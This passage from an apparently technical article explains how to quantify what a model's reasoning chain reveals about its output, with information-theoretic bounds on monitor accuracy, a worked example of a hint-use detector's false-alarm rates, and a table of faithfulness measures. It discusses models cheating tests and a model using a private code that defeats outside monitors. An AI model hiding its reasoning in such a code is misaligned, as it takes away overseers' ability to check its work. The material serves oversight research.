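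The top of the fraction is the probability of the output given the chain that came before it. The bottom is its probability given only the prompt, which the researchers estimate by averaging over 16 chains for the same prompt. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 given its own chain and 0.2 on average across the 16 chains. The ratio is 4, so this chain provides 2 bits of information about the output. With 16 chains, the estimate can't exceed 4 bits, because the average includes the output's own chain.

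A monitor usually wants to know one fact about the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests. If Y is that fact, the information divides into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The first part is about the cheating and the second is about everything else. A chain that describes a program's variable names and layout in detail could have a high total and still reveal nothing about cheating. The paper also proves that

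gain in accuracy from reading the chain ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

with the information measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If the chain contains 0.02 nats about the cheating, even a perfect monitor can gain at most 20 percentage points over one that sees only the prompt.

That comparison favors the chain more than the one in Hase and Potts's test, where the baseline also sees the answer. The theory assumes that Y depends only on the prompt and the output, so a perfect judge of the finished program would not need the chain. The theory can describe how well the chain indicates a bad output, but it leaves out intentions that never affect the output.

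Real monitors fall short of the perfect one in two ways. They may misread the chain and expect the wrong output, which the paper calls the information gap. They may also misjudge the output even when they know what it will be, which it calls elicitation error. The loss of accuracy is at most

√(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

A model that used the private code described earlier would leave an outside monitor with a large information gap. Its text would have high mutual information with its answer, but only a reader who knew the code could use that information. Using the same model as the monitor removes the gap, since the model can predict its own outputs from its own chains. The elicitation error would remain, and a developer would have to trust the model to report on itself.

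### What an alarm is worth

The same mathematics can show how informative a detector's verdict is in practice. METR's detector, described earlier, flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a planted hint (its sensitivity) and cleared 96.2% of those that did not (its specificity).

Suppose half of all runs use a hint. Before the detector gives its verdict, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about each run. If Y is whether the run used a hint and D is the verdict, then

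I(Y; D) = H(D) − H(D | Y)

where H measures uncertainty. For an event with probability p, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The detector raises an alarm in 51.6% of runs, so H(D) is 0.999 bits. The uncertainty about the verdict that remains once we know the truth is 0.060 bits for runs with a hint and 0.233 for runs without one, or 0.147 on average. The verdict therefore provides about 0.85 of the possible 1 bit.

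Now suppose only 1% of runs use a hint, and the detector checks 10,000 of them:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a hint | 99.3 | 0.7 | 100 |
| Did not use a hint | 376.2 | 9,523.8 | 9,900 |

Only 99.3 of the 475.5 alarms, about 21%, are right. There is also less to learn about each run, because always guessing "no hint" would be right 99% of the time. The initial uncertainty is 0.081 bits, and the verdict reduces it by 0.045 bits.

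An alarm would not prove that a run had used a hint, but the detector would still be useful. It would cut the number of runs a person has to check from 10,000 to fewer than 500, and a run without an alarm would have only about a 1 in 13,600 chance of having used a hint.

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on specificity. On the examples METR used while designing the detector, sensitivity was 99.7% and specificity 99.95%. At those rates, about 95% of the alarms in this example would be correct. On new prompts, specificity fell to 96.2%, which multiplies the number of false alarms by 76. To know how likely an alarm is to be correct, a developer therefore has to measure specificity on data like the model's ordinary work and estimate how common the behaviour is.

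### Matching the measure to the question

The measures differ in what they test and in how much access to the model they need:

| Measure | Question it answers | Access needed | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of crediting planted hints | Does the text report an influence that changed the answer? | Control of the prompt, and the full text | The rate changes with the judge and the wording of the hint |
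| Cutting, corrupting or removing steps | Does the answer depend on the text? | Ability to make the model continue from edited text | A model that can redo a missing step looks unfaithful |
| Unlearning a step | Does the model use the stated fact when it answers at once? | Weights | An unchanged answer may mean that the unlearning failed |
| Probes for the answer | Do the activations already contain the answer? | Activations and labelled examples | The model may not use what the probe finds, or may change its mind |
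| Tracing or swapping internal concepts | Do the written steps match steps in the network? | Weights and activations | It covers only part of the computation |
| Expert or language-model judge | Does the text look like a genuine account? | Text | The verdict partly follows whether the answer is right |
| Counterfactual simulation | Does the text help a reader predict answers to altered questions? | Repeated use of the model | The result depends on the reader and the alterations, and a false reason can predict well |
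| Mutual information with the output | How much does the text reveal about the output? | Probabilities of outputs | A private code or a copied answer can score highly |
| Sensitivity and specificity of a monitor | How often does a reader catch a known behaviour? | Text and cases with known labels | Most alarms can be false when the behaviour is rare |
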